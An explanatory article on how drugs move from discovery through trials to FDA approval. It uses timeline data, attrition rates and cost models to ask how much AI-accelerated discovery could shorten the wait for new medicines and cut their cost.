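# Drug development timelines and Eroom's law: does faster discovery bring medicines sooner?

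## How a drug gets from an idea to approval

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine. It begins with laboratory biology and chemistry, continues through studies in animals and trials in people, and ends when a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, approves the drug. Machine learning already helps with the early chemistry. If AI went much further and could produce a promising candidate (a specific molecule chosen for testing as a possible drug) overnight, how much sooner would patients get a medicine, and would they get more medicines?

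In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan doubts that a shortage of candidates is what limits drug development. He argues that researchers rarely lack interesting ideas to start with, but that testing each one is enormously expensive. He has a stake in this argument because he works at Noetik, a startup that applies AI to cancer drugs already in human trials. Judging it requires knowing what happens between the idea and the approval. An imaginary drug makes the steps easier to follow, in this case a pill for chronic nerve pain that blocks one protein on nerve cells.

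### Discovery: from a disease to a candidate

The protein is the pill's target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on. Discovery is the work from choosing a target to selecting a candidate, and it starts with evidence that the protein matters in the disease. *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) gives two examples from pain research. People with mutations that alter a sodium channel called NaV1.7 feel too much pain or none, depending on the mutation. Mice that lack a receptor called P2X7 still sense ordinary pain, but they do not develop the heightened sensitivity to touch and heat that normally comes with inflammation or nerve damage.

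Based on this evidence, the company decides whether to commit money to the target. The protein must be "druggable", meaning that a drug molecule can reach it and change what it does, and the change must help patients without doing them serious harm. Researchers try to check this in several ways because each method has a weakness. For example, a mouse without the gene has lacked it since conception, so its body may have compensated. This work produces the hypothesis that blocking the protein will ease nerve pain. The chemists then assume this is true. If it is wrong, their pill may not work even if they do everything else right.

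Screening comes next. The team needs an assay, a laboratory test that gives a measurable signal when a compound acts on the target. For the pain pill, the assay might use cells engineered to carry large amounts of the protein. Robots dispense the cells into plastic plates with up to 1,536 wells, add a different compound to each well and record the signal. According to Hughes and colleagues, a company typically screens from 200,000 to more than a million compounds per project. Teams can also search a virtual library by computer and test only the most promising compounds.

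A compound that shows the desired activity, and shows it again on retesting, is a hit. Retesting matters because companies store their libraries as frozen solutions in which compounds slowly degrade, and chemists often find that a potent hit does nothing once they make a fresh batch. Other apparent hits only interfere with the test's signal. The team discards molecules that turn up as hits in many screens, checks how the effect of the rest varies with dose, and tests the remaining compounds in more natural cells or tissue. It then groups them by similar structure and ideally takes several groups forward, since it expects some to fail.

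A hit is usually weak and often has other faults as a drug. During lead optimisation, chemists change the molecule piece by piece and test it after each change. It has to bind tightly to the target but not to similar proteins. It also has to dissolve, cross the gut wall and last long enough to act before the liver breaks it down, and it should not block the liver enzymes that clear other medicines. These requirements conflict. For example, making a molecule more potent usually makes it bigger, and bigger molecules tend to have safety problems.

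Hughes and colleagues describe one such project, a search for compounds that block a particular receptor. The first hits were reasonably potent, but they inhibited 30 of 63 other receptors and transporters by more than half and blocked a range of liver enzymes. The chemists suspected that a chemical group shared by all the hits was the cause. Changing it made the compounds more selective without reducing their potency. However, the compounds also acted on hERG, a potassium channel in the heart that drugs must avoid, and little of a swallowed dose reached the bloodstream in rats. Further changes reduced both problems. One resulting compound had an oral bioavailability (the share of a swallowed dose that reaches the circulation) of over 40% in rats and about 80% in dogs.

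A project that goes well works through hundreds of compounds to reach one or two candidates. A tool that could design a candidate overnight would replace this work, but it would not make the target a better choice unless it also improved our understanding of the biology behind that choice.

### Animal studies and permission to test in humans

Preclinical testing takes the candidate and examines its safety and dosing in cells and animals before any person takes it. Together with discovery it makes up the early stages, everything before the first human dose. The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a fictional case study about a small company with a diabetes pill, gives the minimum package for such a drug:

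- evidence that the compound has the intended pharmacological effect;
- studies of its effects on the brain, heart, lungs, liver and kidneys;
- measurements of how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes it;
- short-term toxicity studies in two animal species;
- a laboratory test for damage to genes.

The company uses these results to decide whether the candidate is safe enough to try in people, what dose to start with and which organs to monitor. Animal studies of cancer risk and birth defects usually come later, alongside the human trials, and longer trials need longer animal studies to support them. The FDA is trying to rely less on animals. In June 2026 it announced several measures, including draft guidance on using computer models of a drug's biology to choose the first human dose of some complex therapies.

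Before the first human dose, the company sends the FDA an Investigational New Drug application, or IND. It contains the results of animal tests, a description of how the company makes the drug and keeps it pure, the plan for the first trial, and the qualifications of the doctors who will run it. FDA reviewers may let the trial go ahead, restrict it, or put it on "clinical hold" and explain what the company must fix. Separately, an institutional review board, a panel of scientists and non-scientists, checks the trial plan and the information volunteers will receive.

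Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the FDA's review of Phase I plans focuses on the safety of the trial. For Phases II and III, reviewers also judge whether the trial is likely to yield data good enough for approval. A safe drug that targets the wrong protein can therefore enter Phase I.

### Three phases of trials

The first people to take the pain pill will probably be healthy volunteers. Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people, according to *Phases of an investigation* in the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations. Doctors raise the dose step by step, watch for side effects and measure how quickly the body clears the drug. If the company finds a dose that people can tolerate and that puts enough of the drug into the blood, it can design a trial in patients.

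Phase II is the first serious test of the original hypothesis. Phase I could hardly have tested it, because healthy volunteers have no nerve pain to relieve. Some Phase I trials do enrol patients, and the rules encourage researchers to look for early signs of benefit, but the groups are small and many participants receive doses chosen to establish safety. Animal studies don't settle the question either, because a mouse that stops flinching may be a poor guide to a person with damaged nerves. Pain also rises and falls by itself, and many people feel better on a dummy pill, so researchers need a comparison group and enough patients to distinguish the drug's effect from chance. They could not responsibly give the drug to that many sick people before they knew a tolerable dose.

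A Phase II programme usually involves no more than several hundred patients. It often begins with a small trial to see whether the drug has any effect on the disease, followed by a larger one that compares doses. The programme produces a dose, an estimate of the benefit and a list of common short-term side effects. The company uses these results to decide whether to pay for Phase III, and it normally meets the FDA first to discuss which patients to enrol and what to measure. The main measurement is called the primary endpoint, which for the pain pill would be patients' own ratings of their pain.

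Phase III trials test efficacy again in larger groups, from several hundred to several thousand people, and weigh the drug's benefits against its harms. The larger size is especially important for detecting rare side effects. One that affects one patient in a thousand has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once among 200 patients, and about a 95% chance among 3,000. The results also provide information for the instructions and warnings that doctors read when prescribing the drug.

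The FDA long expected two successful trials at this point, mainly to guard against lucky results. If a useless drug has a 1-in-40 chance of passing one trial, it has a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. According to BioPharma Dive, the agency's leaders said in February 2026 that they would generally require only one pivotal trial, the kind on which an approval rests. The FDA's revised draft guidance of that June is more cautious, describing circumstances in which one rigorous trial plus confirmatory evidence may be enough. Approvals based on one study were already common well before this policy change. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of supporting studies was one. He worries that the evidence for safety and effectiveness has become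 weaker as a result.

### Regulatory review

If Phase III goes well, the company submits a New Drug Application, which includes everything from the animal studies to the final trials. FDA staff first check that it is complete and can refuse to consider it if it is not. Then they review the data, inspect factories and some of the clinics that ran the trials, and negotiate the wording of the label. Sometimes they ask a committee of outside experts for advice. The FDA has to decide whether the drug works for its proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether the company can make it to a consistent quality.

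The FDA sends the company either an approval letter or a "complete response" letter, which explains why it has not approved the drug. The reason may be a small manufacturing problem, or the agency may want another trial. A character in the FDA's case study points out that a company can try again only while it has funding. After approval, the company must keep reporting safety problems and may have to run further studies.

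### Time per drug, drugs per year and cost per drug

The imaginary pill is unusual because it passed every test. Attrition, the loss of candidates that fail or that companies drop, occurs at every stage. Discovery projects fail because no reliable assay exists, the screen yields nothing usable or every promising compound turns out to be toxic. Hughes and colleagues write that drugs fail in human trials mainly because they do not work or are not safe. Failures in trials cost far more than failures in discovery, and income from the drugs that succeed has to cover that cost.

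Attrition is one reason why "faster drug development" can mean several things. The time one successful drug takes is the sum of the stages it passes through, plus any waiting between them. The other two quantities describe a company or a whole industry:

approvals per year = candidates entering Phase I per year × likelihood of approval

cost per approval = research spending per year ÷ approvals per year

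Likelihood of approval here means the share of candidates entering Phase I that regulators eventually approve. The formulas assume a steady flow and ignore the delay between a candidate's entry and its approval. Neither formula includes time per drug. If AI took a year off discovery for every project and changed nothing else, each new medicine would reach patients a year earlier. The yearly number of approvals would rise temporarily as the accelerated projects caught up with the older ones, then return to its previous level. It would stay higher only if companies used the time and money they saved to put more candidates into trials. The same reasoning applies to the pilot programme that the FDA (2026) has proposed to shorten the path from identifying a drug to its first human study.

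If AI doubled the number of drug candidates and the new ones were as good as the old, approvals would eventually double, provided that someone paid for twice as many trials and found the patients for them. No individual drug would arrive sooner, and the cost per approval would hardly change, because most of the extra spending would go on testing candidates that fail. Choosing better targets would allow more candidates to succeed, so approvals would rise and the cost of each would fall, but a successful drug might take just as long as before.

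Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards, after the law describing the steady improvement of computer chips) is the observation that the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted research dollar halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010, while research spending per drug kept growing.

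The number of drugs approved each year also doesn't measure how much patients benefit, because every drug counts as one. Scannell notes that most new drugs offer marginal clinical gains, while a few, such as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, change the lives of billions of people.

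## How long each stage takes, and how much time faster discovery could save

Published estimates of how long a new medicine takes range from about eight years to more than forty, mainly because researchers start counting at different points. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, reviewed 23 papers on the delay between research and treatment, but could compare few of them because the papers measured different things between different points. It helps to distinguish three periods: from the first research on the underlying biology to an approved drug, from the start of a company's project to approval, and from the first human dose to approval.

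### From the underlying science to a drug

In 2008 Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues measured how long treatments took to get from their first description to a highly influential study. They chose treatments that at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had found effective between 1990 and 2004. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a commentary on the paper, puts the sample at 32. The researchers dated each treatment from the first publication on how to prepare, isolate or synthesise it, or from the first patent if that came earlier. The median delay between that date and the influential study was 24 years, and the middle half of the sample took between 14 and 44 years. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes the results at length.

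This figure measures the time to a famous study, not to approval. Some of the substances, such as vitamin E and oestrogens, had been available for decades before anyone claimed they had large survival benefits. Later research contradicted a number of these claims or found smaller benefits, and the median delay for those was 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest. The overall figure therefore includes both delays from slow science and delays before old substances were tried on new problems.

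McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, did count to approval. They took the 138 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014 and counted the papers on each drug's target in PubMed, a large index of medical research. Papers on a new subject tend to accumulate exponentially at first and then more slowly. The authors fitted a curve with this shape:

log N = log L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

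N is the total number of papers by year t, L is the number at which the curve levels off, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint. They dated the start of the research to the point where growth accelerates most (t₀ − 1.32/r) and its maturity to the point where growth slows most (t₀ + 1.32/r). For a subject that eventually reaches 10,000 papers, these points fall at about 7 and 1,400 papers.

The curve fitted the targets of 102 drugs. The median start of research on these targets was 1974, and the research took 25 years to mature. Trials began 28 or 29 years after the research started, and approval came after 36 years. No drug was approved before research on its target had matured. McNamee and Ledley applied the same approach to cancer drugs in *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturity* and found an average of 44 years from the start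 of research to first approval.

The wait is shorter when measured from a later starting point. McNamee and colleagues cite a study by Eder and colleagues that found a median of 22 years for drugs that were the first of their kind, counting from the papers that identified each drug's target or an early version of the molecule. McNamee's curves start about 12 years earlier on average because they include research that made those discoveries possible. The curve for cystic fibrosis, for instance, begins in 1976, when geneticists were first trying to trace the gene responsible, about a decade before they located it.

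### From the start of a project to approval

Companies rarely publish a project's start date, so there is less evidence on this period. In 2010, Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated the length of each stage for a model of research productivity. The model drew on data from 13 large companies and from Lilly itself, according to *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020). The model's durations are assumptions about a typical successful drug and add up to 13.5 years.

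The table also shows two later sets of averages for the stages in humans. DiMasi and colleagues published one in 2016. The other covers 2011 to 2020, with the total from BIO (2021), the US biotechnology trade association, and the breakdown from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

| Stage (years) | Paul and colleagues | DiMasi and colleagues | BIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 1.0 | | |
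| Hit to lead | 1.5 | | |
| Lead optimisation | 2.0 | | |
| Preclinical testing | 1.0 | | |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| First human dose to approval | 8.0 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| Whole project | 13.5 | | |

The DiMasi figures for the three phases run from the start of one phase to the start of the next. They add up to exactly the 80.8 months that DiMasi and colleagues report between the first trial and submission, so they can't be gaps after each phase has ended, as Kimmitt and Vieira describe them. The phases lasted longer than these figures, at 33, 38 and 45 months on average, because companies often start one phase before finishing the previous one.

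Recent figures for the early stages are close to those of Paul and colleagues, who assumed 4.5 years from project start to candidate and one year for preclinical testing. Sygnature Discovery, which has a commercial interest because it sells drug discovery services, puts the average time from project start to candidate at about four years and the best at closer to three. Pammolli and colleagues, using a database of more than 50,000 projects, found a median of 19 months for preclinical testing from 2010 to 2013.

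Several rough checks on the whole project also give similar totals:

- Beall and colleagues, whose work Kimmitt and Vieira summarise, found a median of about 12 years from first patent filing to FDA approval.
- The most innovative cancer drugs took 14.3 years from patent to availability in Britain's National Health Service between 2000 and 2016, as Medical Xpress (2020) reported.
- For nine US startups that developed biological drugs by themselves, *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* gives a median of 13.5 years from first financing to approval.

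Companies may file a patent well after a project starts, so the patent figures probably leave out some of the discovery work. According to McKinsey's *Fast to first-in-human*, getting from a chosen candidate to launch has taken about 12 years on average, three more than Paul and colleagues assumed. Paul and colleagues' total is therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

### From the first human dose to approval

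The time from first human studies to approval is the easiest period to measure because regulators' records cover it. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, used FDA review documents to date the first human studies of 405 of the 440 innovative drugs approved between 2010 and 2020. The median time to approval was 8.3 years and stayed stable over the decade, though individual drugs took from under 5 years to over 20.

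Smith, Hart and colleagues at IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, did a similar analysis in *Accelerating Drug Development*. They found a median of about eight years for drugs that won their first approval anywhere in the world between 2020 and 2024, excluding COVID-19 products. The median was 7.6 years for infectious disease drugs, 9.2 for immune disorder drugs and 8.1 for cancer drugs, though the middle half of cancer drugs ranged from 5.7 to 11.8 years.

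IQVIA also publishes a larger figure for clinical development, a median that reached 10 years in 2025 (*Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval*, 2026). This median covers programmes, each of which is one drug for one disease, whereas Smith and colleagues stop counting when a drug wins its first approval for any disease. Its yearly changes deserve some caution, because *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) gave 9.3 years for 2024, but IQVIA's next annual report put the same year at 8.9.

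It isn't clear that trials have become slower over the longer term either. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016), in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, concluded that they had, based on an average of 6.4 years for drugs approved from 2005 to 2009 and 9.1 years for projects under way from 2008 to 2012. However, the later figure combines separate medians for unfinished projects, so the change of method may explain part of the increase.

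### What fills the years of trials

Phase I comes first, and doctors raise the dose step by step from one small group to the next. Biology determines how long they need to watch each group before raising the dose, but the company decides how quickly to review the results and bring in the next group.

Before a trial site can open, the hospital has to negotiate a contract, train its staff and obtain ethical approval. *Exploration of current situation of psychotropic drugs research and development in China* reports that this start-up stage took an average of 80 days in psychiatric drug trials in China, with a range of 1 to 693 days. Most of these were small trials comparing a generic copy with the original drug, so the average is a poor guide to how long a large international trial would take to start. The wide range does suggest that much of the delay is avoidable.

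Then the sites must find patients. Median enrolment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) explains that cancer trials recruited faster but made up a larger share of the total. Recruitment depends partly on biology, because some diseases are rare, and partly on how many sites are open and how strict the entry criteria are. Brown and colleagues found that drugs with orphan status, a US designation for rare-disease treatments, took about 1.5 years longer to develop after allowing for other factors. Trials of these drugs were smaller, but patients were probably harder to find.

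Waiting for outcomes is the part of drug development that depends most directly on biology. Phase III trials of osteoporosis drugs typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for years, according to Asimov Press. Few participants break a bone in a given year, so a smaller or shorter trial might miss a real benefit. A 2004 study by Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, summarised by Kimmitt and Vieira, found that successful HIV drugs spent about two years in Phase III and review, while drugs for Parkinson's disease, which worsens slowly, spent more than five.

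A programme may pause between trials while the company analyses data, raises money or decides what to do next, though the disease itself doesn't require most of this waiting. Roland reports that these gaps typically added 17 months to a programme in 2024, or about 15% of its length, down from a peak of 32 months in 2022. The IQVIA Institute found that the gaps grew by three months in 2025.

Regulatory review is also organisational, although its length depends on both the regulator and the quality of the evidence. The FDA aims to review a standard application in 10 months and a priority one in 6, and it has approved a few drugs in under 80 days. If the agency doesn't approve a drug in the first round, review takes about 2.3 years longer on average, according to Brown and colleagues.

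The COVID-19 vaccines showed how far these delays can shrink. They took an average of seven months from first trial to emergency authorisation, against a median of more than nine years for other recent vaccines (FDAnews, 2021). Conditions were unusually favourable, though, because governments and companies wanted the vaccines urgently and infections were so common that the trials produced results quickly.

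### The most that faster discovery could save

By Paul and colleagues' figures, the early stages (from choosing a target to the first human dose) take 5.5 of the 13.5 years. If AI reduced them to nothing, a drug would still need 8.0 years of trials and review. Patients would get it 5.5 years sooner, and the whole process would be about 1.7 times as fast (13.5 ÷ 8.0).

This calculation has the form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up only part of it. If a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, then

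overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The early stages take 5.5 of the 13.5 years, so their share of the total time, p, is 0.41. However much faster those stages become, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 1.69.

| Early stages | Whole project (years) | Years saved | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Twice as fast | 10.75 | 2.75 | 1.26 |
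| Ten times as fast | 8.55 | 4.95 | 1.58 |
| Instant | 8.0 | 5.5 | 1.69 |

A tenfold improvement achieves nine-tenths of the possible saving. After that, even enormous gains in speed are worth only a few months.

Assuming that AI could eliminate the early stages overstates its potential, because they include preclinical testing. An animal study of a month's treatment takes at least a month, even though a computer can propose a molecule in seconds. If discovery became instant and preclinical testing still took a year, the project would take 9.0 years and be 1.5 times as fast. The maximum speed-up is also smaller if trials take longer than Paul and colleagues assumed. With BIO's 10.5 years from first dose to approval, the whole project would take 16 years. Instant early stages would make it only 1.5 times as fast, though medicines would still reach patients 5.5 years sooner.

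### How firm is the ceiling?

The calculation holds the length of trials fixed, but better discovery might also shorten them. McNamee and colleagues found that drugs spent an average of 8.5 years in trials if research on their target had matured before the trials began, and 11.5 years if it had not. A company that understands a target well may find it easier to choose the right patients and measurements.

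This saving would be modest for the industry because most of the approved drugs already acted on mature targets. If all of them had taken 8.5 years, the average would have fallen from 9.4 years by less than a year. Some of the difference may also come from how the authors divided the drugs. No drug in the sample won approval before its target matured, so a drug that entered trials five years before its target matured had to spend at least five years in them. The authors caution that showing a link between immature targets and failure in trials would require evidence from failed drugs, which their sample excludes.

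Individual drugs provide clearer evidence that good science can shorten trials. Sotorasib, a pill for lung tumours with one specific mutation, went from first trial to approval in about 2.8 years, according to Smith and colleagues. Tumours shrank in about 36% of patients, and the FDA accepted this as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The fast approval depended on the FDA's willingness to accept that measurement as well as on a precise choice of target and patients. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes a trial's chance of success, which depends on the quality of the drug, from its operational speed, which depends on tasks such as opening hospital sites that a better drug does not speed up.

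A second assumption is that the first attempt succeeds. Most candidates fail, and patients with an untreated disease may have to wait through several attempts. Suppose a drug fails at the end of Phase II, 9.5 years into the project, and a company then starts work on the one that succeeds. The total wait is 23 years. Instant early stages would remove the discovery time for both drugs, saving 11 years and cutting the wait to 12, a 1.9-fold speed-up. In practice companies pursue several ideas at once, so the attempts overlap and the saving is smaller. However, choosing the successful drug first in this example would have cut the wait to 13.5 years without any faster chemistry, which is nearly as good as making the early stages instant for both drugs.

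Finding out that a drug fails can take as long as getting one approved. *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development*, a review, estimates that multiple sclerosis drugs took a median of 9 years from first animal study to FDA approval, and 11 years to failure in trials.

The largest omission from development timelines is the time before anyone could sensibly have started the project. Elexacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, was one of the two fastest in Brown and colleagues' sample, taking 1,043 days from permission to begin human trials to approval in 2019. But McNamee and colleagues date the start of research on its target protein to 1976, 43 years before approval. Experience also helped speed up development, since the same company had already brought three cystic fibrosis drugs to market, each after more than 2,000 days in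 development.

The median time from early research to approval is 36 years. Making the early stages instant would save 5.5 of those years, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Halving the 25 years that research takes to mature would save 12.5 years, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. These estimates are rough because the periods overlap and the medians for each stage don't necessarily add up to the median for the whole process, but they support McNamee and colleagues' suggestion that faster progress in the underlying science could matter more than faster trials.

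How much of that time AI could save depends on what took so long. Some of it went on experiments in cells, animals and patients, which take time however quickly a computer analyses the results. Some went on waiting for methods not yet invented. And some passed because scientists overlooked the practical value of what they already knew. BioCentury's *Timelines illustrate links between fundamental science, innovative therapies* (2018) describes a study of 28 of the most transformative drugs, which traced 80% of them to a handful of fundamental discoveries made decades earlier. According to the study, most key drugs came from research whose relevance to medicine did not become apparent for decades. An AI that recognised such connections sooner could save years that don't appear in a company's project plan.

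## How trial failures drive the cost and the wait

The timeline of a successful drug leaves out the candidates that fail, which are roughly nine in ten of those that enter human trials.

### How many candidates survive

The most widely quoted success rates come from BIO and two partner firms, which tracked drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. About 52% of programmes in Phase I moved on to Phase II, 29% of those in Phase II moved on to Phase III, and 58% of those in Phase III led to an application for approval. Regulators approved 91% of the applications. Multiplying the four rates gives a programme entering Phase I a 7.9% chance of approval, or about one in 13. Phase II has the lowest rate, as expected, because it is the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients.

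Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, put the likelihood of approval at 13.8%, using trial records for more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015. Most of the difference from earlier estimates comes from how they handled missing records. Earlier researchers calculated the rate at which drugs moved from each phase to the next, counting only the moves that appeared in their database, and multiplied the rates. Wong and colleagues wrote an algorithm to follow each drug through its trials for each disease. If the database showed a drug in Phases I and III but not in Phase II, the algorithm counted it as having passed Phase II. When they applied the older method to the same data, their estimate fell to 6.9%.

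The assumption is reasonable, because few drugs reach Phase III without a Phase II trial. But it can only add successes, because a drug that failed in an unrecorded trial and went no further leaves no gap for the algorithm to fill. The 13.8% also excludes programmes still in progress, many of which had already passed a phase or two, and this lowers the estimate. Multiplying the separate rates for the three phases (66%, 58% and 59%, the last including regulatory review) would give about 23%. It seems safest to treat 8% and 14% as rough estimates of the same success rate, since neither method can recover what companies never recorded.

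The measured success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Both figures treat each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme. If a company tests one drug against five kinds of tumour and wins approval for one of them, that counts as one success in five, even though the drug reached the market. When Wong and colleagues counted only each drug's lead indication, the main disease its developer was pursuing, the likelihood of approval rose to 21.6%. An earlier study by Hay and colleagues found a similar gap, with 10.4% for all indications and 15.3% for lead indications.

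By the older method, the likelihood of approval fell from 11.2% in the three years to 2005 to 5.2% in the three years to 2013, then began to recover. The final year of data exaggerates the recovery because some failures had not yet shown up. Over a longer period there is little sign of progress. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 estimates from 25 papers and found that an average of 90% of candidates failed in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. These are simple averages of overlapping datasets, and the figures for the earlier decades often rest on fewer than 300 drugs, so the lower failure rate in the 1980s may not mean much.

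More recent data don't show a break with this record. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, writes that industry-wide success rates were unchanged in 2025, although a small group of AI-enabled programmes did better in Phase I. Higher Phase III success in 2024 raised IQVIA's productivity index, which combines success rates with trial length and complexity, from 10.9 to 11.7, but Roland notes that the index had consistently exceeded 15 until 2019. IQVIA's accounts of productivity in 2025 conflict. According to the IQVIA Institute summary, the improvement was not sustained, but an IQVIA executive writes in Applied Clinical Trials that productivity rose because of stronger late-stage results.

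### Some diseases are much harder than others

The table gives the likelihood of approval for company-sponsored programmes in the dataset that Wong and colleagues used.

| Disease area | All uses | Lead use only |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| Brain and nervous system | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Autoimmune and inflammatory | 15.1% | 20.3% |
| Metabolic and hormonal | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| Infectious disease (drugs) | 25.2% | 26.7% |
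| Heart and circulation | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| Eye | 32.6% | 30.7% |
| Infectious disease (vaccines) | 33.4% | 31.6% |
| All | 13.8% | 21.6% |

Cancer accounts for about two-fifths of the programmes and lowers the overall rate. Without it, the likelihood of approval for all uses would be 20.9%. The large difference between cancer's two columns suggests that much of its poor record comes from companies trying the same drug against many tumours. Even so, cancer has the lowest rate in both columns.

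Drugs appear more likely to be approved when their trials use a biomarker, such as a mutation in the tumour, to admit only patients whose disease the drug is likely to affect. In cancer, Wong and colleagues put the likelihood of approval at 10.7% for programmes that selected patients this way and 1.6% for those that did not. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of selection itself, because researchers can only choose a sensible biomarker when they already understand how the drug works. The advantage also disappeared when the analysis included trials that were still evaluating a new biomarker.

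Published estimates of the likelihood of approval for rare-disease drugs differ widely, partly because studies define rare diseases differently. Wong and colleagues found a likelihood of 6.2%, while an earlier industry study had reported 25.3%. The earlier study excluded cancers from its definition. When Wong and colleagues did the same, their figure rose to 13.6%.

### Why candidates fail

Lack of efficacy is the most common recorded reason that drugs fail in late trials. Harrison (2016), in *Phase II and phase III failures*, cites it as the reason for about half of the failures in those phases between 2013 and 2015. Most of the others involve safety problems or a company's decision that the drug no longer fits its plans or would not earn enough.

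Over a longer period, Filipova and colleagues found that about 77% of failures in human trials had biological causes, including poor efficacy, safety problems, and trouble with how the body absorbs or clears the drug. The other 23% or so were commercial, strategic or unexplained. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and they use the result to argue that animal studies predict human responses badly. They registered their methods in advance, and the broad split is plausible. But this split does not show that a different laboratory test would have caught the failures.

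Companies choose which reason for a failure to announce, and the categories overlap. A drug may be unprofitable because its effect is weak, so a "commercial" failure can also be an efficacy failure. "Lack of efficacy" can itself have several causes. The target may have had little to do with the disease. If the target was right, too little of the drug may have reached it, the trial may have enrolled the wrong patients, or the researchers may have measured the wrong outcome. Better chemistry mainly helps when too little of the drug reaches the target.

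### What one approval costs

Failures add to the cost of a successful drug because the industry has to start many projects to finish one. Suppose that a project costs c in a given stage, and that a project entering the stage has a probability P of eventually winning approval. On average, 1 ÷ P projects must enter the stage for each approval, so the stage costs c ÷ P per approved drug. Adding up all the stages gives

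cost per approval = c₁ ÷ P₁ + c₂ ÷ P₂ + … + cₙ ÷ Pₙ

The probability P is the product of the success rates of the current stage and every later one. In Paul and colleagues' model, for example, a drug entering Phase III has a 70% chance of passing and then a 91% chance of approval, so P is 0.637. Each Phase III project costs $150 million, so the phase costs about $235 million per approved drug.

The cost of developing a drug also includes the cost of capital. Investors who put money into a drug can't use that money elsewhere until the drug starts to sell, and they expect a return for waiting. Economists account for this by multiplying each stage's cost by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the annual return that investors require and t is the number of years between the middle of the stage and approval. Paul and colleagues used 11%. At that rate, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.84.

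The next table works through the whole model, with costs in millions of dollars.

| Stage | Cost per project | Chance of passing | Projects per approval | Cost per approval | With cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 1 | 80% | 24.3 | 24 | 94 |
| Hit to lead | 2.5 | 75% | 19.4 | 49 | 166 |
| Lead optimisation | 10 | 85% | 14.6 | 146 | 414 |
| Preclinical testing | 5 | 69% | 12.4 | 62 | 150 |
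| Phase I | 15 | 54% | 8.6 | 128 | 273 |
| Phase II | 40 | 34% | 4.6 | 185 | 319 |
| Phase III | 150 | 70% | 1.6 | 235 | 314 |
| Regulatory review | 40 | 91% | 1.1 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 263.5 | | | 873 | 1,778 |

A drug that passed every stage on the first attempt would cost $263.5 million to develop. Failures add about $610 million, which is 70% of the total spending. Schuhmacher and colleagues report that about a third of the total goes to discovery and preclinical testing and nearly two-thirds to the three phases of trials.

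The early stages take such a large share of the cost because many projects go through them for every drug that reaches the market. Lead optimisation costs $10 million per project, a fifteenth of the cost of Phase III, but nearly 15 projects have to go through it for each marketed drug, because most of them produce a molecule that later fails.

### Cheaper discovery or fewer failures?

AI might make discovery cheaper, or it might raise the success rate in Phase II, for instance by helping companies choose better targets. The table shows how each change would affect the model's cost per approval, in millions of dollars, with everything else unchanged.

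| Change | Cost per approval | With cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 873 | 1,778 |
| Discovery takes no time but costs the same | 873 | 1,664 |
| Discovery costs half as much | 764 | 1,441 |
| Phase II success rises from 34% to 50% | 683 | 1,325 |
| Discovery is free | 654 | 1,104 |

Halving the cost of discovery saves $109 million per approval. Raising Phase II success to 50% saves $190 million, because each approval then requires fewer projects in Phase II and every earlier stage. For each approval, the projects a company has to start fall from about 24 to 17, and the candidates that enter human trials fall from 8.6 to 5.8. Companies would have to cut the cost of discovery by 87% to save as much through cheaper discovery alone.

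Including the cost of capital narrows the gap. Discovery comes first, so it ties up money longest, and a saving there is worth more to investors than the same saving in a late trial. With that cost included, raising Phase II success saves $453 million and halving discovery costs saves $337 million. Free discovery would save $674 million, and Phase II success would have to reach about 65% to match that. Cheaper discovery is therefore worth having, but choosing drugs fairly modestly better saves more than designing them much more efficiently.

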